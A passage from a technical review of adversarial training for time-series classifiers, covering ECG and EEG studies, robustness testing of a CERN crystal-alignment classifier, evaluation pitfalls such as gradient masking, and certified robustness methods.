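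Results are reported as AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. For an ejection fraction of 40% or less, ordinary training reached 0.94 on the full data and 0.88 on a tenth of it. Adversarial training on the full data matched or slightly beat ordinary training. On the 10% subset, it came within 0.03 of ordinary training on the full data at every ejection fraction threshold.

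The gains were larger for patients with pacemakers, whose ECGs are dominated by the device's pulses. The 10% subset would have included only about 270 of their ECGs. The table gives the AUROC for this group after training on that subset.

| Training | Ejection fraction ≤ 50% | ≤ 40% | ≤ 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial, attacking every ECG | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
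| Adversarial, altering the signal directly | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Ordinary training on the full training set reached 0.69 on the hardest threshold, so adversarial training recovered most of the performance lost by training on the smaller set. The last row shows that simpler perturbations of the raw signal gave part of the benefit.

To explain why this works, Yang and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test sets in the network's internal representation. It was 8.0 for the original training set, 8.1 for the adversarial examples and 6.1 for the two combined. The adversarial ECGs seem to fill in parts of the test distribution that the originals miss, but only when combined with the originals.

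The confidence intervals come from resampling the test set, so they do not show how much the result would change with a different 10% of the training data. All the ECGs come from one hospital. Yang and colleagues also trained a baseline on ECGs with added random noise. Comparing against this baseline would show whether the adversarial direction matters, but they give its results only in a chart. They report no tests under adversarial attack.

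### Budget, network size and amount of data

In the threshold example, with classes at 1 and 2, adversarial training must give up some accuracy when the budget exceeds 0.5 because no threshold is then safe for both classes. This matches the theory of the trade-off. The gains on EEG came at budgets below a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas the PGD-trained networks of Han and of Siddiqui and colleagues lost clean accuracy at 0.1 and 0.3. Budget is only one possible reason for the difference, since these studies also used different data and networks.

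Larger networks seem to tolerate larger budgets. On MI4, clean accuracy peaked at a budget of 0.01 for EEGNet and 0.03 for the two larger networks. DeepCNN gained most on MI2, rising from 68.4% to 77.2% at 0.05, the largest budget tried there. When Chen, Wang and Wu varied the number of filters in a single architecture, the best budget generally rose with the number of parameters, as it did for the EfficientNets.

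In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) also attribute a large drop in clean accuracy to too little capacity. They trained ensembles of ECG networks normally and then continued training on adversarial examples. On PhysioNet 2017, which has one channel and four classes, clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 83.4%. On CPSC 2018, which has 12 channels and nine classes, it fell from 80.3% to 58.4%, while accuracy under the weakest PGD attack rose only from 33.0% to 40.4%. For this retrained ensemble, the paper lists identical accuracies under PGD and a smooth attack at all four strengths, so one set is probably a copying error, but that doesn't affect the clean accuracy.

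Twelve-channel data does not always lead to such a loss. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on smooth adversarial examples from PTB-XL, a large public collection of ECGs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, was 0.795 on clean ECGs, compared with 0.796 after ordinary training. Under the smooth attack, adversarial training raised the score from 0.532 to 0.712.

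Neither ECG study found a gain in clean accuracy with its full training set, and the Boston study found little gain. This agrees with the image experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training raised clean accuracy only when training data were scarce, and with the small gain on CERN's sensor data. Scarce data does not guarantee a gain, though, because many UCR training sets are tiny and AdvProp brought no significant gain across the archive. Most of the clear gains on brain and heart signals came where the training data represented the test data poorly, either because the signal had changed between sessions or because a group of patients was rare.

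Adversarial training can also improve a model's performance after it is fine-tuned on new recordings. According to *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram*, adversarially trained ECG models did better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning on new datasets. Their area under the precision–recall curve, a score suited to rare conditions, was 0.732, compared with 0.685 for the ordinary models. They also needed roughly a quarter of the data to reach similar performance, although they were often less accurate on clean data before fine-tuning. A hospital with few labelled ECGs might accept that lower initial accuracy in a model it intends to retrain.

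## Fine-tuning a beam-loss classifier at CERN

Nearly all the experiments so far used public benchmarks or archived recordings, but Fink and colleagues worked on a classifier that helps operators align equipment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre particle accelerator. Further training on newly generated PGD examples helped it withstand attacks on more signals without losing accuracy on unaltered ones. Their findings about measuring robustness may be more useful to other researchers. The original network was fairly robust, but a standard attack that ignored how the software prepares its input made it look almost defenceless.

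### Finding the angle of a crystal

Some particles in the LHC's beam stray from the core and form a halo around it. Halo particles can damage the machine, add background noise to the detectors, and heat a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting. Since 2023, the LHC has used bent crystals to steer the halo of its heavy-ion beams into an absorber. *Machine learning based crystal collimator alignment optimization* (Ricci, D'Andrea and colleagues, 2024) reports that a crystal a few millimetres long can deflect particles as strongly as a magnetic field of hundreds of tesla. This works only if the particles enter almost parallel to the crystal's planes of atoms, so operators must align the crystal very precisely.

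To find the right angle, operators slowly rotate the crystal and watch two beam-loss monitors, which are radiation sensors. At that angle, the crystal traps particles between its atomic planes and guides them away, an effect called channeling. Losses then fall at the sensor beside the crystal and rise sharply at the sensor beside the absorber.

Ricci and colleagues trained a network to recognise this pattern. It classifies a window of both signals as "channeling", "no channeling" or "partial well", a weaker trapping effect that operators want to avoid. The network is small, with two convolutional layers, an average over time and a final layer that gives three scores. Experts labelled 1,689 windows from hundreds of scans. On the 296 windows in the test set, the network has a clean accuracy of 93.9%.

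During a scan, the window moves forward one reading at a time, and the network classifies it again after each move. The operator looks for the stretch where the probability of channeling is high, and a numerical method then refines the angle. CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC* describes a first test on lead-ion beams, after which the team decided to build the model into the operators' software.

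Nobody is known to have attacked this system. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that sensor noise or disturbances in the environment can also change a network's input in harmful ways. An attack algorithm can therefore search for the worst noise that could plausibly occur. If the network reports channeling at a poor angle, the operator may stop the scan too early and the crystal will clean the beam less well. If it misses the right angle, the operator has to repeat the scan, which uses up scarce beam time.

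### Noise that both sensors share

The threat model reflects two sources of noise. The electronics of each sensor add small errors of their own, while fluctuations in the beam affect both sensors at the same moment. Fink and colleagues therefore write the change to channel c at time t as

δ(t, c) = σ_c · [ ε_com · u_com(t) + ε_ind · u_ind(t, c) ]

where σ_c is the channel's standard deviation in the window and every u lies between −1 and 1. The shared part u_com has one value per time step, and the separate part u_ind has one per time step and channel. In the main tests, ε_com was 0.10 and ε_ind was 0.02. Fink and colleagues chose these values from the noise in ordinary recordings, as a cautious upper limit on what the sensors might produce.

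If the crystal signal has a standard deviation of 4 and the absorber signal 0.5, the shared part can raise the crystal reading by 0.4, but it must raise the absorber reading by 0.05 at the same moment. The separate parts can add or subtract another 0.08 for the crystal and 0.01 for the absorber.

At any time step, the two changes can differ by at most 0.04 standard deviations. An ordinary L∞ budget with the same maximum change, 0.12, would let them differ by up to 0.24. The structured budget covers only about 31% of the combinations that the L∞ budget allows at each time step.

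The restriction matters because channeling shows up as opposite movements in the two signals. Apart from the small part of the noise that can differ between signals, noise that fills in the dip at the crystal must also raise the peak at the absorber. An attacker with an ordinary L∞ budget could fill in the dip and lower the peak at the same time.

Even so, an attack within this budget is much harsher than real noise of the same size. PGD optimizes up to 1,890 values together to do the most harm, whereas the effects of random errors would largely cancel out when the network averages over time.

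### Signals that no sensor could produce

The software rescales each channel of a window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before passing the window to the network. Windows differ in length because CERN sets the length from the crystal's bending angle and the size of each rotation step, so the software adds zeros at the front until each channel has 630 values.

Researchers usually test a network by attacking the numbers it receives, which here are the rescaled readings. Adding a constant to all of them, as in the earlier example, or changing just one gives an input that no raw signal could produce, because the software always rescales a channel to a mean of 0. For example, a channel with the readings (1, 1, 3, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so rescaling gives (−1, −1, 1, 1). An attacker who adds 0.1 to the last value gets (−1, −1, 1, 1.1), which has a mean of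 0.025.

Rescaling the altered values again would make them possible, but would change them to roughly (−1.00, −1.00, 0.95, 1.05). This removes half of the attacker's change to the fourth value and shifts the third value, which the attacker had not changed. An attack that depended on the original change may no longer work.

Fink and colleagues prove that every L∞ budget around a rescaled window, however small, contains impossible inputs. Almost all the inputs in the budget are impossible, because a channel's 400 readings must satisfy two equations, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation, and a random point in the budget will practically never satisfy either. The zeros at the front cause a similar problem, since an attack may alter values that no sensor recorded.

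### Putting the preprocessing inside the attack

The remedy is a wrapper, an extra layer in front of the network that carries out the same preparation as the real software. PGD then searches over the noise variables u instead of the network's input:

1. Start from the raw window and choose values of u between −1 and 1.
2. Build the altered signal from the raw window and u, using the noise formula above.
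3. Compute the altered signal's own mean and standard deviation, rescale it, and set the padded positions to zero.
4. Run the network, trace the gradient of the loss back through steps 3 and 2 to u, take a PGD step, and clip u to the range from −1 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Every signal found this way stays within the noise budget and could have passed through the real software. The gradient accounts for the rescaling, so it does not steer the attack toward adding a constant to a whole channel, which step 3 would remove. Existing attack libraries work unmodified because they can treat u as an ordinary input with an L∞ budget of 1.

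The wrapper doesn't make it possible to prove that the network is robust, because formal verification tools would need special approximations for the variance, square root and division in the rescaling step. Fink and colleagues therefore rely on attacks, which can show only that a window is vulnerable.

### How far off the naive attack was

Fink and colleagues ran PGD with two widely used libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They recorded the robust accuracy each library reported, then passed each altered window through the real software and counted the attack as successful only if the prediction still changed. The figures below are percentages.

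| Attack | Reported by the library | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Full wrapper, Foolbox | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Full wrapper, ART | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Wrapper using the original window's mean and standard deviation | 77.7 | 86.8 |
| Wrapper that may also alter the padding | 71.6 | 91.9 |
| One budget of 0.12 for all values, with rescaling and padding applied | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| One budget of 0.12, applied directly to the network's input | 9.5 | 76.7 |

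The naive attack in the last row succeeded on 268 of the 296 windows by the library's count, but the check confirmed only 69 of those successes. The library's figure alone would have made the network look useless under noise.

The same mistake occurs with images. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that experimenters often feed altered images into a model without its usual resizing and cropping. The attacks were less effective with these steps included.

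Checking the examples afterwards does not fully correct for a badly designed attack. In the third and fourth rows, robust accuracy after the check is higher than with the full wrapper. The attack that could alter the padding made some of its changes to values that the software later reset to zero, so it missed real weaknesses. It would have made the network look almost as accurate under attack as on clean data.

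The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the first. The check should accept only noise within the structured budget, and the full wrapper searches exactly that set, so the wrapper should lower accuracy at least as much. But 66.9% and 76.7% are both lower than 79.4%. The check may have accepted noise that broke the structured budget. If it didn't, PGD with the wrapper missed weaknesses on at least 37 windows, and the original network's true robust accuracy is at most 66.9%. PGD probably did miss some, because the two libraries also disagree by 13 windows even though Fink and colleagues gave them identical settings.

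### What fine-tuning gained

Fink and colleagues defended the trained network by continuing to train it on PGD examples, which they recomputed as its weights changed. They tested the network before and after this fine-tuning at three perturbation budgets. The "before" figures match the Foolbox result in the previous table, so they probably used that library.

| Shared and separate budgets | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Windows gained, out of 296 |
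|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9 | 94.3 | 1 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 14 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 20 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 55 |

The largest gain, 18.6 points, comes at twice the noise level that Fink and colleagues consider a cautious upper limit. At that limit, the gain is 6.8 points and the network still fails on about one window in seven. Fink and colleagues conclude that aligning crystals without human supervision remains difficult.

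Fine-tuning reduced the attack's effect by a larger share when the noise was small. At the lowest noise budget, the attack lowered the number of correctly classified windows by 20 for the original network and by 7 for the fine-tuned one, or about two-thirds less. At the highest budget, the drops were 162 and 108, or one-third less.

Clean accuracy improved by only one window. Fink and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples acted as extra data in a small training set, but a one-window gain is too small to support any explanation. Still, the defence did not visibly reduce accuracy on unaltered signals. The gain of 14 windows at the lowest budget is less certain than the gain of 55, because it is only about as large as the 13-window difference between the two attack libraries.

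The meaning of "robust accuracy" in these figures is also uncertain. The printed definition counts a window as robust if the attack cannot change the network's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. The original network misclassified 18 clean windows. If some of those predictions did not change under attack, they count as successes, and the share of altered windows that the network labelled correctly could be up to 6 points lower than the table shows. The fine-tuned network misclassified 17 clean windows, so this would barely affect the comparison between the two networks.

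### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Fink and colleagues remark that fine-tuning gave better robust and general accuracy than full adversarial training, but they did not include this comparison in their evaluation and give no figures for it.

Work on images offers a plausible reason. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) describes how, during long adversarial training, a network's performance on test images peaks early, both with and without an attack, and then declines while its performance on training images keeps improving. A short run of adversarial training that starts from an already accurate network can stop before the decline. With fewer than 1,400 windows left for training at CERN, overfitting of this kind seems likely.

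*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can also reduce the need for data, because the original network has usually learned from a much larger dataset. This advantage probably doesn't apply at CERN, where the original network had only the beam-loss windows to learn from. The same paper finds that FGSM examples, which take little computation to generate, work surprisingly well for fine-tuning image models, without the instability they often cause in training from scratch. That could help with a large archive of sensor data, but computing time is hardly a concern with so few windows.

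Fink and colleagues do not report the number of PGD steps, the training budget or the length of the fine-tuning. Someone repeating the defence on another sensor would have to find these settings again, and the strength of the test attack is hard to judge without the number of steps.

### Sixteen windows in a row

Operators look at the probability curve over a whole scan, so they would probably ignore a mistake that lasts for a single window. A mistake that persists as the window moves forward is harder to recognise. Fink and colleagues call a run of misclassified windows an adversarial sequence. They require it to be consistent, meaning that a reading keeps the same altered value in every window that contains it.

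Fink and colleagues computed a single perturbation for a whole recorded scan, optimised to cause as many mistakes as possible in windows 190 to 205 while staying within the main noise budget. It changed the network's answer from "channeling" to "partial well" throughout this region and left the rest of the scan unchanged. The probabilities also changed smoothly from one window to the next, so the curve had no sudden jumps that might have alerted an operator. Mistaking channeling for partial well leads to an unnecessary second scan. They did not try to produce the opposite mistake, a convincing run of false channeling at a poor angle.

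The network's design helps explain why the mistake persisted. It applies the same filters at every position and then averages over time, so a pattern that causes a mistake in one window should have nearly the same effect after the window moves by one reading. Fink and colleagues give a related argument about margins. If the wrong class leads by 1.0 and each move can reduce that lead by at most 0.1, the mistake will last for at least nine more windows, whatever the new readings are.

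Fink and colleagues used one scan for the demonstration, which they chose because it contained all three classes, so it gives no success rate. The run was also short, at sixteen windows, or about 16 seconds if the data had one reading per second, as in the recordings CERN describes. The first and last windows share all but 15 of their readings. Fink and colleagues do not report how long an attack could keep the mistake going.

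They also give no defence against such sequences and report no result for the fine-tuned network under this attack. Fine-tuning should help somewhat, though how much is unknown. All the windows must share one perturbation, so the attacker has less freedom in each window than when attacking it alone, and any window that resists the noise breaks the run.

*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) gives a guaranteed minimum for a model's performance over a whole stream. The guarantee holds even if an attacker can alter a reading again in every new window, which the consistency rule at CERN does not allow. However, the bound on the damage is a sum with one term for each altered reading in a window, so with as many as 630 readings, the guarantee might be too weak to be useful.

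### What the defence has not faced

Fink and colleagues used PGD both to train the network and to test it. They don't report testing the fine-tuned network against a different attack, such as SWAP or a black-box search, so the gains may be partly specific to PGD.

The noise model leaves out some disturbances that seem likely in practice. If the crystal turned slightly faster or slower than in the training scans, the signal would be compressed or stretched in time, which counts as a small change only under a warping-based budget. A gradual change in the beam could shift the readings by much more than 0.12 standard deviations over a scan. There is also no test with random noise, which would show how the network behaves under ordinary rather than worst-case conditions.

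CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for a major upgrade, and its successor is due to start in 2030, so no one can test the fine-tuned network on live LHC beams before then. But most of the missing tests need only the recorded scans. Researchers could attack both versions of the network with other methods, and run the sequence attack on hundreds of scans instead of one.

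## How the experiments were tested and what weight they bear

Fink and colleagues describe the robust accuracy of their CERN network as an upper bound on the true figure. The same applies to every robust accuracy in the experiments so far, because each one counts the series on which a particular attack failed. PGD training makes time series classifiers harder to fool, but few experiments tested this well enough to show by how much.

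### Upper bounds, steps and restarts

If PGD finds a change within the budget that alters the label, the network is vulnerable at that series. If it finds none, there may still be one that it missed. Fink and colleagues point out that exhaustive search is NP-complete, so in practice experimenters rely on attacks.

Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than any one of them. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 series correctly. One attack causes errors on 30 of these and another on 25, with 15 series in common. Tested separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 50% and 55%, but together they cause errors on 40 series, so the true figure is at most 40%. Han reports six attacks separately. The PGD-trained InceptionTime kept 50.9% accuracy under SWAP, the most damaging of them, and the share of series classified correctly under all six would probably be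 lower.

The tests must also generate new adversarial examples against the defended network, because a white-box attacker would use that network's own gradients. Sarkar and colleagues instead reused old examples, as did Belkhouja and colleagues in their DTW-AR tests.

An iterative attack should be able to cross the allowed range, so its step size times its number of steps should be at least 2ε. Han's BIM and PGD attacks could move a total of 0.5, well over the required 0.2, and the PGD attack of Siddiqui and colleagues could move just far enough. The search can still get stuck, so careful testers restart it from many random points.

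An experiment on images shows how much restarts can matter. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network kept 57.4% accuracy under the standard attack and 57.2% under a 100-step attack without restarts. An outside tester then ran a 100-step attack with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. The standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

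Testers can check whether an attack has reached its limit by making it stronger until accuracy stops falling. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) compared 100 and 1,000 PGD steps and found only a marginal difference. Such a plateau does not prove that a stronger attack would fail. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports that most existing attacks overestimate robustness even with many iterations, partly because their random starting points take no account of the model. Siddiqui and colleagues used ten restarts. Han started PGD almost exactly at the clean series and mentions no restarts.

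### Gradient masking

More steps do not help if the gradients are misleading. If a classifier rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 before using it, a tiny change to a reading of 0.30 leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and BIM leave the input unchanged. But adding 0.06 changes the rounded value to 0.4, which may be enough to change the label. The network looks robust only because the attacker's gradient is useless, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

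In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and circumvented seven. One of the two that held up was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways in which a defence can spoil gradients:

- It breaks the calculation, as rounding does, so that the gradient is missing or wrong.
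- It adds randomness, so that the gradient changes on every pass.
- It feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over, so that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

Some results are signs of gradient masking, such as a single-step attack doing more damage than one with many steps, or an attack without gradients beating a good gradient attack. Another sign is accuracy that stays above zero even when the perturbation budget is large enough for an attacker to turn any series into one from another class.

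Defensive distillation on InceptionTime looks suspicious because Han's network kept 48.0% accuracy under one FGSM step and 48.3% under 1,000 BIM steps, when the longer attack should do more damage. PGD training also gave nearly equal figures, 57.9% and 57.7%, but probably because it made the loss almost linear within the perturbation budget, as intended. An attack without gradients would help show whether the distilled network is robust, but Han leaves black-box tests to future work. Nobody in these experiments raised the budget until a defended network failed completely.

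### Averaging over random draws

Against a defence that distorts its input at random, the remedy is to average the gradient over K random draws of the distortion, A₁ to A_K, before taking each step:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign( (1/K) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(θ, Aⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y) ) )

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that random transformations of the input protected an image network until the attack averaged the gradient over 10 draws of the transformation. The averaged gradient points in a direction that raises the loss for most draws.

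Robustness results also depend on how accurately the attack computes gradients. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), the designers of BaRT, a random transformation defence, reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Their test attack only approximated the gradients of the transformations, and a stronger attack with exact gradients showed that this figure was far too optimistic.

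Han's average of six networks has not been tested against an attack of this kind. Han argues theoretically that the attacker's gradient no longer matches the network, but the argument covers noise built from single draws and does not apply to an averaged gradient. It also leaves open whether harmful changes exist within the budget.

The defence would also be easy to attack properly. Once the random draw is fixed, Han's distortions add constants, multiply values by zero or one, or take weighted averages, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient. Two of the six networks involve no randomness, since one receives the original series and another a smoothed one.

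BIM and PGD already do some averaging if the distortion changes at every step, but inefficiently. If a single draw gives the correct gradient sign at some time step 55% of the time, the expected movement in the right direction after 1,000 attack steps of 0.0005 is 1,000 × 0.0005 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.05, half the allowed 0.1. If the gradients vary roughly normally, averaging 100 draws at each step raises the share of correct signs to about 90%, and the attack reaches the limit after about 250 steps.

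Han's robust accuracies for the average of six are therefore probably too high by an unknown amount. The average of six beat PGD training on InceptionTime by a mean of only 2.8 points, a lead that a better attack could easily erase. The PGD-trained network has no random layer, so its figures do not have this problem.

Testers can also underestimate robustness. A randomised network that labels a clean series correctly 95% of the time gets it right ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A tester who runs ten restarts and counts any wrong answer as a successful attack would therefore report a large loss of accuracy even if the attack had no effect. Testers can avoid this by classifying each altered series many times and estimating how often the answer is correct.

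### Guarantees from certified methods

A certified method gives a lower bound instead, in the form of a distance within which no change can alter the label, whatever attack someone invents later. The self-ensemble of Dong and colleagues provides one by voting over 1,000 noisy copies of a series. If the winning class has a share p of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, a simplified form of their formula guarantees the label for every change with an L2 size up to

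σ · √( −ln( 4p(1 − p) ) )

With σ = 0.4, this gives 0.40 for p = 0.9 and 0.72 for p = 0.99. A share of 0.5 gives zero. In practice, a cautious estimate from the 1,000 votes replaces p, so a small chance of error remains.

The protection this offers depends on the dataset. Covering every change of up to 0.1 per time step, the budget in Han's tests, requires an L2 radius of 1.29 on ChlorineConcentration and 1.73 on CricketX. On CricketX, the self-ensemble with σ = 1.6 reached an average radius of 2.19 at 75.4% accuracy. On ChlorineConcentration, σ = 0.4 gave an average radius of only 0.53 at 58.5% accuracy. Raising σ to 1.6 increased the radius to 3.27 but lowered accuracy to 54.9%. All twelve models tested at that noise level scored between 53.7% and 55.1%, as expected if they gave nearly every series the same label, which is easy to certify.

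*Fortifying Time Series* extends the idea to DTW, for detectors that flag anomalies in a sliding window. Its starting point is an L2 radius r from noisy copies. For each time step, it then finds how far any value within four steps lies from the value at that step. With M as the largest of these distances and R as their combined L2 size, the certified DTW radius is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and 0 otherwise

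For a window of 50 steps with r = 0.5, if every distance is 0.05, R is 0.35 and e is 0.31. If every distance is 0.1, R is 0.71 and there is no guarantee. A flat signal can get a certificate, but one with sharp spikes, such as a heartbeat, often cannot. Across the detectors and datasets, the share of windows with any certificate ranged from 10.6% to 99.9%. The detector with the highest share had an F1 score of 0.003, so it was almost useless.

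The DTW guarantee is also limited, because it covers only series that the ordinary L2 certificate already covers. The proof shows that every series within DTW distance e lies within L2 distance r. Neither the guarantee nor the certificate covers a recording that starts late and has a large L2 distance from the original. The DTW-certified detectors did resist a DTW attack better than L2-certified ones, but the attack's budget of 1.0 was far beyond the average certified radii of 0.01 to 0.35, so this was another empirical result.

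Adversarial training can protect against larger perturbations than certificates can cover without a large loss of accuracy, but it offers no guarantee. An adversarially trained network also classifies a series in one pass, while the self-ensemble needs 5,000 passes for a certificate. For a sensor with a known, small noise level, the certificate may be worth the extra computation. No one appears to have certified a time series classifier under DTW this way.

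### The tests side by side

The column on clean accuracy refers to the defended model.

| Experiment | Training attack | Test attacks | Fresh? | Datasets | Clean accuracy reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathore and colleagues | FGSM, stored | FGSM, BIM | Unclear, perhaps not | 54 | No |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | PGD, TRADES | Random noise, FGSM, PGD, Boundary, SIMBA | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Pialla and colleagues | SGM, stored | SGM | Probably | 128 | No |
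| Belkhouja and Doppa (TSA-STAT) | TSA-STAT | Attack of Karim and colleagues | Unclear | 9 | Yes |
| Belkhouja and colleagues (DTW-AR) | DTW-AR | DTW-AR, random warps, FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner | No | 5 in the main tests | Yes |
| Belkhouja and colleagues (RO-TS) | Changes with a GAK penalty | FGSM, PGD, random noise | Unclear | 9 | No figures |
| Han | PGD, 40 steps | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Gradient Method, Carlini–Wagner, SWAP | Yes | 128 | Yes |
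| Sarkar and colleagues | Slope-sized changes, stored | FGSM, BIM | No | 8 | Yes |
| Ismail Fawaz (AdvProp) | AdvProp | None | – | 85 | As charts |
| Chen, Wang and Wu | PGD on aligned data | AutoAttack and others | Apparently | 5 | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues (children's ECGs) | PGD inside an autoencoder | None | – | 1 | Yes, as AUROC |
| Fink and colleagues | PGD, fine-tuning | PGD | Yes | 1 | Yes |

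### How much could be chance

A robust accuracy p measured on n test series has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The fine-tuned CERN network had a robust accuracy of 57.8% on 296 test series, so its standard error is 2.9 percentage points and a rough 95% interval runs from 52% to 63%.

Both CERN networks classified the same windows, so the gain is more certain than this interval suggests. It depends only on the windows where the networks differ. If fine-tuning corrected g windows and introduced errors on b others, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(g + b). At the largest budget, the gain was 55 windows. Fink and colleagues do not report g and b separately, but this gain is at least 3.2 times the chance level. At the smallest budget, the gain of 14 windows is between 1.8 and 3.7 times the chance level, depending on how much the two networks' errors overlap.

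These calculations treat the windows as independent, although several may come from the same scan. They also leave out the variation between training runs, which can be large, as in the clean accuracies reported by Siddiqui and colleagues.

Accuracy on a single UCR dataset can be very noisy. With 20 test series and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 11 points. Averaging over many datasets greatly reduces this noise. If a typical dataset had a standard error of 5 points, the average over 128 datasets would have a standard error of less than half a point. Han's gains from PGD training, between 4.6 and 12.4 points on InceptionTime, are therefore too large for small test sets to explain. The 3.9-point gap between Han's results under BIM and PGD, two nearly identical attacks, is more concerning. It is larger than the lead of the average of six over PGD training under the Gradient Method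 (0.5 points) and PGD (2.1 points).

### Newer attacks

SWAP, from 2023, is the newest attack that any defended network in the table has faced. SFAttack, by Gu and colleagues, is in principle a harder test. It concentrates its noise on a shapelet, the stretch of a series that best separates the classes, and filters out low-frequency noise. It also steers each series towards the most similar other class. On InceptionTime, it succeeded about as often as PGD, at 82.6% to PGD's 84.1% on an ECG dataset and 89.5% to PGD's 87.1% on speech sounds. Its noise on the ECGs had less than half as much low-frequency content as PGD's.

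A network trained with an L∞ budget might have little protection against noise concentrated in part of a series. An L2 change of 1 moves each value by 0.1 when spread over 100 steps, but by 0.2 when concentrated in 25 steps, which exceeds the training budget. Gu and colleagues attacked only undefended models, and Baronov and colleagues tested GENADA only on undefended classifiers, so nobody has measured this.

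### Which results carry weight

The best evidence that adversarial training works comes from three experiments, by Siddiqui and colleagues, by Chen, Wang and Wu, and by Fink and colleagues. All three teams trained on PGD examples and found a clear gain in robustness. Attacks without gradients supported the finding in the first two experiments, and in the third, every altered signal was one that the real software could receive. But together the experiments cover only seven datasets, and Siddiqui and colleagues published their robust accuracies only as curves. Han's results extend the finding to the whole UCR archive. The improvement Han found is credible because accuracy rose under all six attacks on both architectures, but the reported robust accuracies are upper bounds.

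The FGSM results of Rathore and colleagues, the SGM results of Pialla and colleagues and the results for the three frameworks from Washington State University are weaker evidence. They show that training on an attack helps against that attack or against reused examples, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps against an attacker who studies the defended network.

Clean accuracy is easier to trust because it does not depend on the strength of an attack. Han's loss of 1.6 points and the lack of a significant gain from AdvProp both come from large collections of datasets. The gain on aligned brain recordings appeared in all 15 combinations of dataset and network. Because the three networks share the same data, it is safer to count only the five datasets, and five gains out of five would happen by chance one time in 32.
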